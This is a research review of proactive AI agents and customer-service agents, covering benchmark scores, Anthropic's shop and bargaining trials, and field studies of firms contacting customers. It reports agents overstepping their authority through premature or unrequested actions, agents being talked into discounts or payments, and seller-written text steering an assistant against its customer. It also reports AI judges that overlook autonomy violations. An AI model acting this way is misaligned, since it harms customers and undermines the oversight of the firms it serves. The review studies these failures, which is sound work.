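|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
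| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.13 | 10.25 | 7.38 | 10.50 | 7.00 | 72.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.75 | 15.13 | 6.75 | 10.88 | 8.38 | 69.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.63 | 17.88 | 0.88 | 21.38 | 14.63 | 65.25 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.63 | 15.63 | 0.13 | 24.25 | 16.13 | 56.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.88 | 29.88 | 0.13 | 27.63 | 19.25 | 55.75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.38 | 27.38 | 0.00 | 25.38 | 19.75 | 55.13 |

Across all ten models, about 69% of responses only notified the user and about 16% carried out an action. The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and 61.20% of those were premature, excessive or both, which Pei and colleagues call over-proactivity. It accounted for more than half of rejections for every type of need and in every area of life, but for only six of the ten models. Help came too early almost three times as often as too late.

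The 61.20% depends on where the researchers placed the tests. They spread them evenly over each scenario's events, so an agent that always intervenes will be early in many of them, and a different mix of early and late points would give a different percentage. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents would overstep in ordinary use. But the models intervened about 89% of the time, even though they were told to do so only when it would be useful now and could always choose to do nothing. In terms of the threshold model, they acted as if unwanted help did very little harm.

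Each response also has only one verdict, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have disagreed. When two people reviewed each scenario before the test, they disagreed on 170 of the 400. Reviewing scenarios is a different task from judging responses, but this disagreement suggests that small gaps between models don't mean much. The annotators also had similar backgrounds, and other people might want more or less help.

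### Why a test has to score restraint

Qwen3.8-27B was never wrongly silent, but it stayed silent only three times in 800, and just 55.13% of its responses were acceptable. If a test counted only missed needs, Qwen would rank first of the ten models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model overall, would rank ninth. A firm that trained its agent on such a test would end up with one that almost always sends a message, whether or not the customer needs it.

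Scoring correct silence changes this. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent 241 times, and the annotators agreed with 182 of those decisions. It ran an average of about 17 commands before an acceptable silence and about 15 before an acceptable intervention.

A comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how much silence can matter. At the 623 decision points where the researchers had verdicts on both models, Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Flash. Its acceptable interventions rose by 6 points relative to Flash's, but its acceptable silences fell by 21, so its decisions were acceptable 15 points less often overall. Intervening more isn't always a mistake, since Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 points more often than the smaller and older Qwen3.5-9B and was acceptable 14 points more often. The models in each pair differ in other ways, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of intervening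 more.

Looking things up before offering a reminder seems to help. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders from agents that had read something in the database or files, and 41% from agents that hadn't. Comparing responses at the same point in the same scenario, and allowing for differences between models, reduces the gap to about 9 percentage points.

### A week with a simulated user

HALO resets everything before each test, so an agent's mistakes don't affect later tests. Proactivity-Gym, presented in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* in September, follows an agent and a simulated user through seven to ten days. In each of its ten scenarios, what happens later depends on what the agent did earlier.

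In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks on Monday whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent answers the question, and also works out that Jordan's laptop needs a £10 cable and arranges to check the stock the next morning. On Tuesday Jordan has only 20 minutes on the phone, but reviewing the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing a warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon and the warranty can wait, so the agent should deal with the purchase and explicitly postpone the warranty discussion. If the order goes ahead, photos on Friday show that the seller sent the wrong cable. On Sunday the monitor's price falls by £15, and Jordan can claim back the difference.

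What the agent may do without asking depends on which of three versions of Jordan it is working for. One wants to approve a purchase plan before the agent even saves it. Another lets the agent save the plan but not place the order. The third has authorised the £160 purchase in advance. All three want to approve any claim before the agent submits it.

The researchers tested each of nine models in two or three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. They ran each of the 23 combinations 90 times. They measured how good the work was, whether the agent did the urgent task first and postponed the other, and whether it went exactly as far as the user wanted. Language models acting as judges also rated how much a user would trust the agent.

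Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 65.1 out of 100 for its work. It got the priorities right 51.7% of the time and the degree of autonomy right 52.4% of the time. Every other model averaged below 20% on priorities and between 39% and 51% on autonomy. The scores for priorities are low partly because an agent that picked the urgent task still failed if it didn't mention the other one. Agents picked the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other task only 11% of the time.

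The harness also made a big difference. Opus 5 got the priorities right in 41% of runs with Claude Code and 62% with OpenClaw, although its match with the user's wishes on autonomy was lower with OpenClaw (50%, compared with 54%). So a firm can't assume that a model's score will carry over to its own software.

The main tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the most time to reason, the score for its work rose from 50 to 59, but it chose the right degree of autonomy only slightly more often. This suggests that more reasoning does little to help a model judge how much it is allowed to do.

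### What people minded and AI judges overlooked

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* also reports a study in which 30 students and professionals familiar with AI read scenarios and imagined being the user. In some scenarios, the agent always got the task right but sometimes ignored the user's wishes about approval. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting those wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it began respecting them again. In one sequence, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43 after a single lapse, even though participants rated the agent's final action as highly appropriate.

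Participants minded unauthorised action more than unnecessary questions. In some comparisons, they chose between an agent that finished the work but acted with the wrong degree of autonomy and one that had the right degree but left the work incomplete. When the user had asked to approve actions first, participants chose the incomplete work 68% of the time. When the user had told the agent to go ahead alone, they chose it only 15% of the time, and mostly preferred the agent that finished the work but asked first. This supports requiring more confidence before acting than before asking. Still, one participant stopped trusting an agent that twice asked for approval after the user had told it not to.

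Timing mattered even more than quality. Participants would accept only 27% of offers of correct help that got in the way of what they were doing, but 98% of offers of help prepared while they slept, even if they had to correct it in the morning. In those scenarios, the agents prepared documents and ran experiments. A person can check that work before using it, but a new flight booked overnight is harder to correct.

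The AI judges' ratings of trust had a correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the work (where 1 is a perfect match), but only 0.23 with whether the agent acted with as much autonomy as the user wanted. For example, the judges gave Claude Opus 5 more than 4.5 out of 5 for being understandable and competent, although it got the degree of autonomy right only about half the time. The paper concludes that AI judges often confuse doing the task well with keeping the user's trust.

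The evidence for this is good but indirect. Competence is one of the five qualities that make up the trust rating, so some link with the quality of the work is inevitable. The people and the AI judges also rated different interactions. But the people's trust fell sharply when only the agent's respect for their wishes changed, and the judges' ratings hardly reflect that. A firm that relied on AI judges to monitor its agent could get excellent reports even if the agent regularly exceeded its authority.

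HALO gives another reason for caution. Pei and colleagues trained two small models on 7,600 of the annotators' verdicts, and the better one correctly predicted 56% of a further 400. Always answering "acceptable" would be correct for about 55% of the whole dataset. Larger models may well do better.

### Predicting when real people want help

Language models helped write the scenarios in both HALO and Proactivity-Gym. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real work instead. Volunteers, mostly students, let the researchers take a screenshot every second and log which programs were in use. More than 500 hours of work yielded 28,528 events. About a quarter of these involved an AI tool such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT, and the researchers treated them as the moments when the person wanted help.

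A model received the previous five minutes of a person's activity and had to predict whether they were about to turn to an AI and, if so, what for. The test also included similar-looking moments when the person had carried on without AI, so a model couldn't succeed just by detecting idleness.

The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. It caught 81% of the moments when people turned to an AI, but 39% of its interventions would have been false alarms. GPT-4o-mini caught 96%, but 47% of its interventions would have been false alarms. These scores imply that people wanted help at about half of the test moments. An agent that interrupted every time would therefore score 67% on F1, a standard measure that combines the share of needs an agent catches with the share of its interventions that are right. With plain prompts, the six models scored between 66% and 70%, hardly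 better than an agent that always interrupts.

False alarms could be more common in practice, because people want help less than half the time. If they wanted it at a quarter of moments, which is roughly AI's share of the recorded events, about two in three of DeepSeek's interventions would be unwanted, given its error rates. The true share of unwanted interventions is probably lower, because the test left out the easy cases where nobody would think help was needed.

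Models did no better at predicting what people wanted. The best model was right 38% of the time. Always guessing "information lookup" would be right about 35% of the time if the test had the same mix of purposes as the full dataset. Tang, Tang and colleagues conclude that when to help is easier to predict than how, but the two scores aren't comparable, because random guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no question and much less on one with more than a dozen possible answers.

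These models are older than most of the ones in HALO, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current AI would do. The results on training data will probably stay relevant for longer. Training on 741 real examples raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from 57% to 74%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62%. When the researchers had a language model simulate people's decisions to use AI, the simulated decisions were spread too evenly over time, whereas real people used AI in bursts. So an agent that does well in model-written scenarios may still misjudge when to offer help to real people.

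Opening a chatbot is an imperfect sign of wanting help, though. Someone may be happy to ask a question but annoyed if software interrupts with the answer. The recordings also can't show needs that the person never noticed, where proactive service could add the most. In *JARVIS-Bench*, published in November, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this by having people keep daily logs and mark when they would have liked an agent's help. Their test has 254 moments from 15 people, who wanted help at 111 of them. Zhang and colleagues describe current models' performance on this task as weak.

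### Too much help or too little

Unlike HALO's agents, which often did too much, agents in Proactivity-Gym often did too little. When the simulated user had authorised them to carry out a task alone, they made no valid attempt in 77% of cases. Even Claude Opus 5 made no valid attempt in 46% of cases.

A newer test found similar hesitation. In November, *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in a simulated company. The agent searched an employee's messages, calendar and files for unfinished work and tried to do it, with advance permission for every change. Overall scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. The weakest models often missed the work, and Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked half of the 120 tasks. Middling models found most of the tasks but often stopped short of doing them.

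These results differ partly because the tests count different things as success:

| Test | What the agent faces | What counts as success | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | One moment in a fictional person's life | Useful help at the right time and within the agent's authority, or justified silence | One human annotator |
| Proactivity-Gym | Seven to ten days with a simulated user | Good work, sensible priorities, and the degree of autonomy the user wants | Fixed rules and two AI judges |
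| ProAgentBench | Five minutes of recorded computer use | Predicting whether the person turned to an AI, and why | What the person actually did |
| AutoBuddy | One employee's messages, files and records on one day | Finding the unfinished work and completing it correctly | Automatic comparison with the correct result |

HALO gives agents many chances to act too early. The 77% in Proactivity-Gym covers only tasks the agent should have carried out alone, so the only possible mistake about autonomy was to do too little. AutoBuddy authorises everything, so it can't show whether an agent would respect a refusal. The models and instructions also varied, which may explain some of the difference in results.

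HALO itself contains both kinds of mistake. Among the well-timed responses that annotators rejected, 76% of executed actions went too far, while 53% of reminders didn't help enough. Both seem to happen because agents don't adjust well to the person and the situation. If so, making an agent more cautious in every case would prevent some unauthorised actions but make it less useful to customers who had told it to go ahead.

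### From personal assistants to firms

The assistants in all of these tests work for the person they are helping. A firm's agent may know less about what the customer wants, as in the overnight example, although an airline knows much more about its own flights. A firm may also gain from a particular outcome, as when an airline avoids a refund by rebooking the customer. The agents tested had no owner with separate interests, so the tests can't show how much such interests would distort an agent's decisions.

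The annotators in HALO also judged what happened to fictional people, and each rejected response counted the same. Waking a passenger unnecessarily does far less harm than an unwanted rebooking, but each would count as one unacceptable response. An agent could therefore improve its score by sending fewer pointless reminders while still occasionally making a very damaging purchase. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that actions at the same level can differ in how easily the user can reverse them and how much trouble they cause. A firm could adapt the test by recording how much each mistake harms the customer, including the time it takes to put right.

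## Tests of agents that handle customers' business

A proactive agent has to judge whether someone wants help and then carry out the task correctly. An airline's agent that rightly decides to move a passenger still has to book the right flight, at the right price and under the airline's rules. Researchers mostly test the second skill separately, by giving an agent a clear request and checking whether it does what was asked. The agents in these tests are usually reactive, but they have a lot of autonomy because no employee checks their actions before they take effect.

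### A simulated customer and a written policy

The best-known tests of this kind began with *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, which builds customer service agents. *τ-bench* simulates an online shop and an airline, each with a database, a written policy and tools for reading and changing the records. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

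One customer, for example, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money, and to know both amounts. The agent should calculate that the return saves $54.04 and the exchanges save $41.64, tell her both amounts, and return the bottle.

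Afterwards, a program compares the database with the only correct result. The agent passes if the two are identical and its messages included the information the customer needed. This makes marking quick and objective, and an agent that makes a change nobody asked for will fail. But an agent that returned the bottle without asking the customer to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass, so a pass doesn't prove that the customer authorised the change.

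A good score also doesn't prove that the agent used the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the shop's policy from the instructions given to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model's success rate fell by only about 4 percentage points, presumably because the shop's rules are close to common sense. Removing the airline's policy, which has odd rules about baggage and fare classes, cut the model's success rate from 33% to 11%.

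### Succeeding every time

A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so an agent that handles a request well today may get the same request wrong tomorrow. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

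To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. For each task they calculate

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over all the tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in three attempts out of four, three of the six possible pairs are both successes, which makes pass^2 50% for that task.

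GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all of eight attempts, was just under 25%. This is usually, and rightly, quoted as a sign of unreliability, but pass^8 would have been even lower, about 2% (0.61⁸), if every task had been equally hard. GPT-4o must therefore have got some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time.

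Two agents with the same average success rate of 75% can pose different risks to a firm. If one agent has a 75% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 10%. If the other always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^8 is 75%. The firm could make the second agent quite safe by sending the tasks it fails to employees, provided it can work out which those are. This wouldn't work with the first agent, because every task carries the same risk.

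### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Agents have nearly solved some of the older tests. In June 2025 Sierra released τ²-bench, which added technical support for phone customers, who have to carry out some of the steps themselves. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom*, a scoreboard run by an independent testing company, is 99.1%. The current version, τ³-bench, was released in March 2026 and added voice calls and a simulated bank. It also corrected mistakes in the older tasks. Amazon had found many of these mistakes in an audit. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, some of the tasks had specified the wrong action as the correct one, so some of the failures in earlier results were probably caused by errors in the test.

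The banking test is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks and a library of 698 documents covering the bank's products, procedures and tools. The average task draws on about 19 documents and takes between nine and ten tool calls. The agent has to find the relevant rules itself, and many of the tools appear only in the documents.

| Test | Date | Best model | Single attempt | Repeated attempts |
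|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | Under 25% (eight) |
| Airline | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 35% | – |
| Phone support | 2026 | JT-35B-Flash, GLM-5.2 | 99% | – |
| Bank | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 13% (four) |
| Bank | Later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37% | 21% (four) |
| Bank | December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51% | – |

The GPT-5.5 result comes from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on the bank test, and the latest result comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. The two organisations ran their tests separately, so the scores may not be fully comparable. Still, the best score has roughly doubled in nine months, although the best agent gets about half the tasks wrong.

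Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best single-attempt score in March still rose to just 40%.

When τ³-bench launched, voice agents completed fewer tasks than text agents in Sierra's comparison. Text agents that reasoned before replying completed about 85% of the tasks, and text models without reasoning about 54%. Voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. If an agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it can't confirm who the caller is and the rest of the call fails. Noise can also drown out a customer's "yes" when they confirm a cancellation. Victor Barres, one of the test's developers, reported in May that voice agents had closed most of the gap with non-reasoning text models in about eight months.

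### How agents break the rules

Shi and colleagues used language models to classify the failures at the bank. In about 23% of failures, the agent searched badly or guessed what the customer meant instead of finding out. For example, when one customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed this meant credit cards. In about another 14.5%, the agent lost track of how the bank's products affect each other. For example, it might recommend a savings account with a promotional boost when another account paid more without one.

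About 5% of failures involved doing things in the wrong order. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically refuses an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the two requests in the order the customer had mentioned them. In about 4% of failures, the agent took the customer's word for something it should have checked. After the system showed that a dispute was still under review, one customer claimed that all the disputes had been approved and asked for the money, and many agents paid.

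Sierra also reports that many models did what the customer asked and then took an extra action that seemed helpful, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a replacement card. This problem is close to over-proactivity, since even an agent built to answer requests can start acting on its own initiative partway through one. According to Sierra, Claude Opus 4.7 took fewer of these extra actions than its predecessor.

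Another test, AutomationBench-AA, penalizes rule-breaking more severely. It has 657 tasks from sales, finance, customer support and other office work, spread over 40 simulated business applications. An agent gets partial credit for completing part of a task, but scores zero on that task if it breaks any business rule. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the test in July, every model broke some rules. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the best, with 15 completed objectives for every violation. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on average but completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of tasks. A firm that looked only at the average could badly overestimate how much work the agent can do unsupervised.

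Like HALO, these tests rely on invented situations. Shi and colleagues checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to spoil the task. This shows that the simulated customers mostly followed their instructions, but not that they behaved like real customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for real ones.

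### Small error rates at scale

The tasks in the banking test are deliberately hard, so an agent that fails half of them won't necessarily fail half of a real bank's requests, many of which are simple. Suppose a firm's agent gets 99.5% of its actions right. Its pass^8 would be 96% if its mistakes were independent, but it would still get 5,000 of every million actions wrong.

How those errors are spread also matters. Random errors affect different customers in different ways, much like slips by employees. But an agent can also make the same mistake every time. If 0.5% of an airline's bookings have their own refund rule and the agent misreads it, the agent will be right 99.5% of the time overall but wrong for every customer with that type of booking. Employees misread rules too, but a few hundred of them are less likely to misread the same one in the same way.

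Human review might not catch this quickly. If an employee checks 100 actions chosen at random, there is a 61% chance that the sample will contain no errors. Checking some actions of every type would work better, because the sample would then include actions affected by the misread rule.

Checking where an agent makes errors, and not only how many it makes, may become more important as models improve. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested nine models on filing tax returns and found that the stronger models' remaining errors were concentrated in a few areas. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. A tax service using it could have a good overall record while often making mistakes on the returns of customers with large medical bills.

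The firm can correct a shared fault everywhere at once and search its records for everyone affected, but somebody has to notice the fault first. A customer who asked for a refund will probably complain if the wrong amount arrives. If the agent changed something without being asked, the customer may not know to check.

### Running a shop

In June 2025, Anthropic described Project Vend, an experiment it had run with real goods and real customers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, did the physical work.

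The shop lost money. When offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would bear the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts and free items. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

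Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a much more successful business. The agent ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and had better tools, including customer records, a web browser and a stock list showing what each item had cost. It now rarely lost money over a week. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Because so much changed at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

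A second AI agent, brought in as a manager, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up revenue in a different way. Anthropic attributes this partly to the manager and shopkeeper running on the same underlying model and sharing many blind spots. After the first phase, it had already warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. A firm that uses one AI agent to check another should therefore not count this as an independent check, let alone as human review.

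Customers could still manipulate the agent. One persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the AI manager, and the agent eventually announced that an employee was the shop's new chief executive. When someone reported thefts, it tried to hire them as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. Both agents also agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which US law forbids, and cancelled it only after an employee told them it was illegal.

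Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which led the agent to treat customers as a friend would. The agent often gave away the firm's money to whoever asked, whereas people usually worry that a firm's agent will favour the firm over its customers. Anthropic limited the damage by never giving the agent the means to pay suppliers, so that a person would always approve purchases.

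### Agents that bargain for people

In a later trial, AI agents represented both sides of each sale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a week in December 2025 when Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and an interview of less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then posted offers, bargained and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the actual goods. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way in the real world.

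Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One participant's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well but didn't know what he owned. If it had asked him, he could have stopped the purchase.

The market ran four times in parallel, and only one of the runs counted for real. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker one. This random assignment makes it possible to measure what a better agent is worth:

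- People with Opus completed about two more deals on average.
- For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly 12–13% per deal.
- In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice that their agents bargained worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank the results of all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a difference that could be due to chance. A few dollars are easy to miss when each run also produced a different set of purchases. But if customers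 can't tell that their agent bargains badly, they have no reason to switch to a better one, and competition won't do much to improve agents' bargaining.

Telling an agent to bargain harder didn't help either. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

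This was a small, friendly market of volunteers who worked together, and one company made all the agents. Businesses that trade with customers' agents will have more to gain from exploiting them. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a whole market, from search and negotiation to payment, with AI agents acting for both customers and businesses. Researchers can use it to test how susceptible the agents are to manipulation and bias without risking anyone's money.

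### How sellers can influence a customer's agent

A customer's agent can favour a product for bad reasons even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured what makes AI shopping agents choose one product over another. Their choices depended heavily on where a product appeared among the options, and different models favoured different positions. Changing the interface didn't easily remove the bias. The agents preferred lower prices and better reviews, but models varied widely in how much weight they gave to each.

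Sellers and platforms can profit from an agent's weaknesses. For example, a platform could charge more for the positions that a popular agent picks most often. An update to the model can also change which products the agent tends to choose, so a customer who has tested an agent once can't be sure it will keep choosing the same way.

Sellers can also influence an agent on purpose, because it has to read what they write about their products, and they can include text meant to direct it as well as inform it. In October, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested how much such text could affect what customers agree to. They used three existing systems for proactive personal assistants, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six other language models or copies of GPT-5 as the customers. In each test, the assistant could recommend one of three options, and the customer made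 the final decision. The seller controlled only the text attached to its own product and had no access to the customer's data.

Simulated customers approved the seller's product more often in all 18 combinations of system and customer. On average, approval rose from 10% to 87% in one system, from 16% to 63% in another, and from 27% to 61% in the third. Approval also rose for products that were worse than the alternatives, though customers still approved them less often than better ones.

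A manipulated recommendation could contain only true statements. The assistant used what it knew about the customer's needs to explain, often accurately, why the seller's product would suit them. Wang and colleagues showed simulated customers a set of saved recommendations. The customers accepted 91% of those that correctly connected the product to their needs, compared with 56% of those that promoted it without making that connection. Making the second kind more than twice as long raised acceptance only to 60.5%. The customers rejected every recommendation that got their requirements wrong.

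So asking the customer for approval may not protect them. In one system, the assistant recommended a competing product 47% of the time under normal conditions, but never when the seller's text was directing it. The customer authorised the purchase for good reasons, but without hearing the case for the alternatives. Unlike the shopping agent described earlier, whose own platform had told it to favour certain sellers, this assistant was following the seller's instructions. The company that built it was at fault only for failing to keep those instructions out.

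The influence sometimes lasted through a longer conversation. In 25 further tests, the assistant tried to get the customer to do something such as join an event or take on unpaid work, and the customer could object. With manipulated text, the assistant supported the outside party's goal at some point in 92% of conversations, compared with 32% without it. The number of customers who fully approved rose from two (8%) to six (24%), which is too few to say much about the size of the effect.

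All of these customers were simulated, and every product met their basic requirements, so the figures don't predict how many real people would give in. Wang and colleagues didn't test defences. A company that sells shopping agents could still use their design by running each purchase twice, with the same product facts but different text from the seller, and counting how often the agent's recommendation changes.

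## Field studies of firms that contacted customers first or acted for them

Field studies can measure whether real customers move to a rival company or lose the habit of reading their bills. Simulations can't measure either, though they can test whether customers would approve or refuse an offer. Most of the careful field studies predate AI agents. In some, a firm contacted customers who hadn't asked for help, and the customers decided what to do. In others, a payment or pension system acted for people automatically.

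### A call that drove customers away

A South American mobile phone company tried to keep its customers by phoning them about plans that would save them money. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) randomly assigned 54,089 customers to get a call and 10,058 to get none. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers assigned to get a call left the company, compared with 6.4% of the others.

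The advice was sound, judging by the customers' past spending. They paid a fixed monthly fee for a somewhat larger amount of credit, and when it ran out they bought more without a bonus. The average customer was on a plan of about $38 but spent more than $110 a month. The callers suggested plans of $47 or $63, which had higher fees but would have cost less overall. They also offered an extra $15 of credit a month for three months. Only 828 people (1.5%) accepted. The calls drove away about 1,950 customers, more than twice the number who accepted.

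Ascarza and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the call reduced customers' inertia. Their plans renewed automatically, and the call reminded them that they could change. Even customers who turned down the offer were more likely to switch plans in the next three months than customers who got no call (8.2% compared with 6.5%). This remained true after adjusting for differences in plans and past spending.

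The second explanation is that the call drew attention to how much people were paying. Ascarza called it "a wake-up call" in a Columbia Business School article. The call increased departures by 4.8 percentage points among customers whose spending varied a lot from month to month, and by 2.7 points among the rest. The effect was also larger among customers whose spending was already falling.

Simply hearing from the company was probably not the cause. At about the same time, the company texted other customers to offer a discounted handset in return for an 18-month contract. Of those who didn't accept, 0.54% left within three months, compared with 0.41% of similar customers who got no text, a difference that could be due to chance. But few of these customers left even without a text, so contact may have been less likely to make them leave.

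A firm could easily have mistaken this campaign for a success, because only 5.9% of the customers who accepted the offer left, slightly below the rate among those who got no call. The comparison is unfair because customers who were already thinking of leaving had little reason to accept. An AI agent that learned only from accepted offers would make the same mistake and continue the calls.

### Contact that kept customers

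Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo, in *Target the ego or target the group*, got the opposite result at a multinational company that sells television, internet and phone service. Every month from June 2014 to January 2015, a statistical model picked out households likely to leave, 45,023 in all, and the researchers randomly chose which of them the call centre should phone. By January 2016, being put on the call list had cut a household's chance of leaving by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%.

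The company reached only 51% of the households on the list. If unanswered calls had no effect, the calls that got through cut departures by about 3.7 points. Callers began with a satisfaction survey. If the household seemed content, they explained why its current contract was suitable and made no offer. If it seemed likely to leave, they could offer a cheaper package with fewer channels or slower internet, or take $3 or $7 off the monthly bill. About a third of the households on the list got an offer.

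The researchers also randomised whether the company phoned the household's friends, whom they identified from records of evening and weekend calls. Phoning both the household and its friends cut departures by another 1.3 points, although the households got the same offers equally often. Phoning only the friends made no measurable difference. Godinho de Matos and colleagues suggest that friends may have spoken better of the company, or told the household that they had asked for a lower price and couldn't get one.

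Early contact also helped at a large cloud computing provider in 2011. Retana, Forman and Wu, in *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support*, analysed a field experiment in which 366 of 2,673 new customers received guidance on the basic features of the service. In the first week, the guidance halved the number of customers who left and cut the number of questions they asked by 19.55%. Both effects faded within a week, but the customers who got guidance used the service 46.57% more over eight months. The effects were strongest among people with less experience of the provider.

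### Why the results differ

The three firms differed in what they told customers, whom they told and when:

| | Mobile plans | Household telecoms | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the contact revealed | The customer had been overspending | The company was willing to listen and might charge less | How to use the service |
| Effect on habits | Prompted people to rethink a plan that renewed by itself | Often reached people with a decision coming up anyway | Came before any habit had formed |
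| Who was chosen | High spenders, whether or not they were likely to leave | Households that a model predicted would leave | New customers |
| Timing | After at least seven months with the company | Before the household asked to leave, with an average of 31 days left on its contract | At the start |

Which customers a company contacts probably matters a great deal. About 94% of the mobile customers would have stayed for the next three months without a call, so the company was mostly interrupting people who weren't about to leave. The AI critics described earlier did the same kind of harm when they interrupted agents that would have succeeded. The household company focused on people more likely to be thinking of leaving already, so it had less to lose by reminding them that they could.

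Mobile customers could also leave at any time without a penalty, while the household company's deals often tied customers to a contract. Within about a month, households on the call list had added an average of about 71 more days to their remaining contracts than households not on it. The company paid its callers more for getting these commitments. Some households may therefore have stayed because leaving had become expensive rather than because they were happier.

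The content of the message seems to matter too. Godinho de Matos and colleagues describe two studies in which customers were offered a survey or a gift rather than told that they had been paying too much. In an earlier pay-TV study, asking likely leavers to fill in a satisfaction survey reduced departures, and did so more profitably than giving them cinema tickets. In a trial by Ascarza, Ebbes and colleagues at another mobile company, randomly chosen customers who were about to have their accounts suspended received free credit. These customers used their phones 35% more, and the people they were in touch with became less likely to leave.

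There are too few trials to tell how much each of these differences contributed. But a firm can't assume that useful information will make customers loyal, or that a message that worked for one group will work for another.

### Good for the firm, good for the customer

All three trials counted a customer's departure as a failure. It was one for the mobile company, since the calls reduced its revenue by an average of $3.60 a month for each customer on the list. But the call may have been very useful to a customer who discovered they were overspending and left, depending on where they went, which the researchers couldn't observe. The country's three mobile companies sold similar plans, so some of those who left might have saved just as much by taking the advice.

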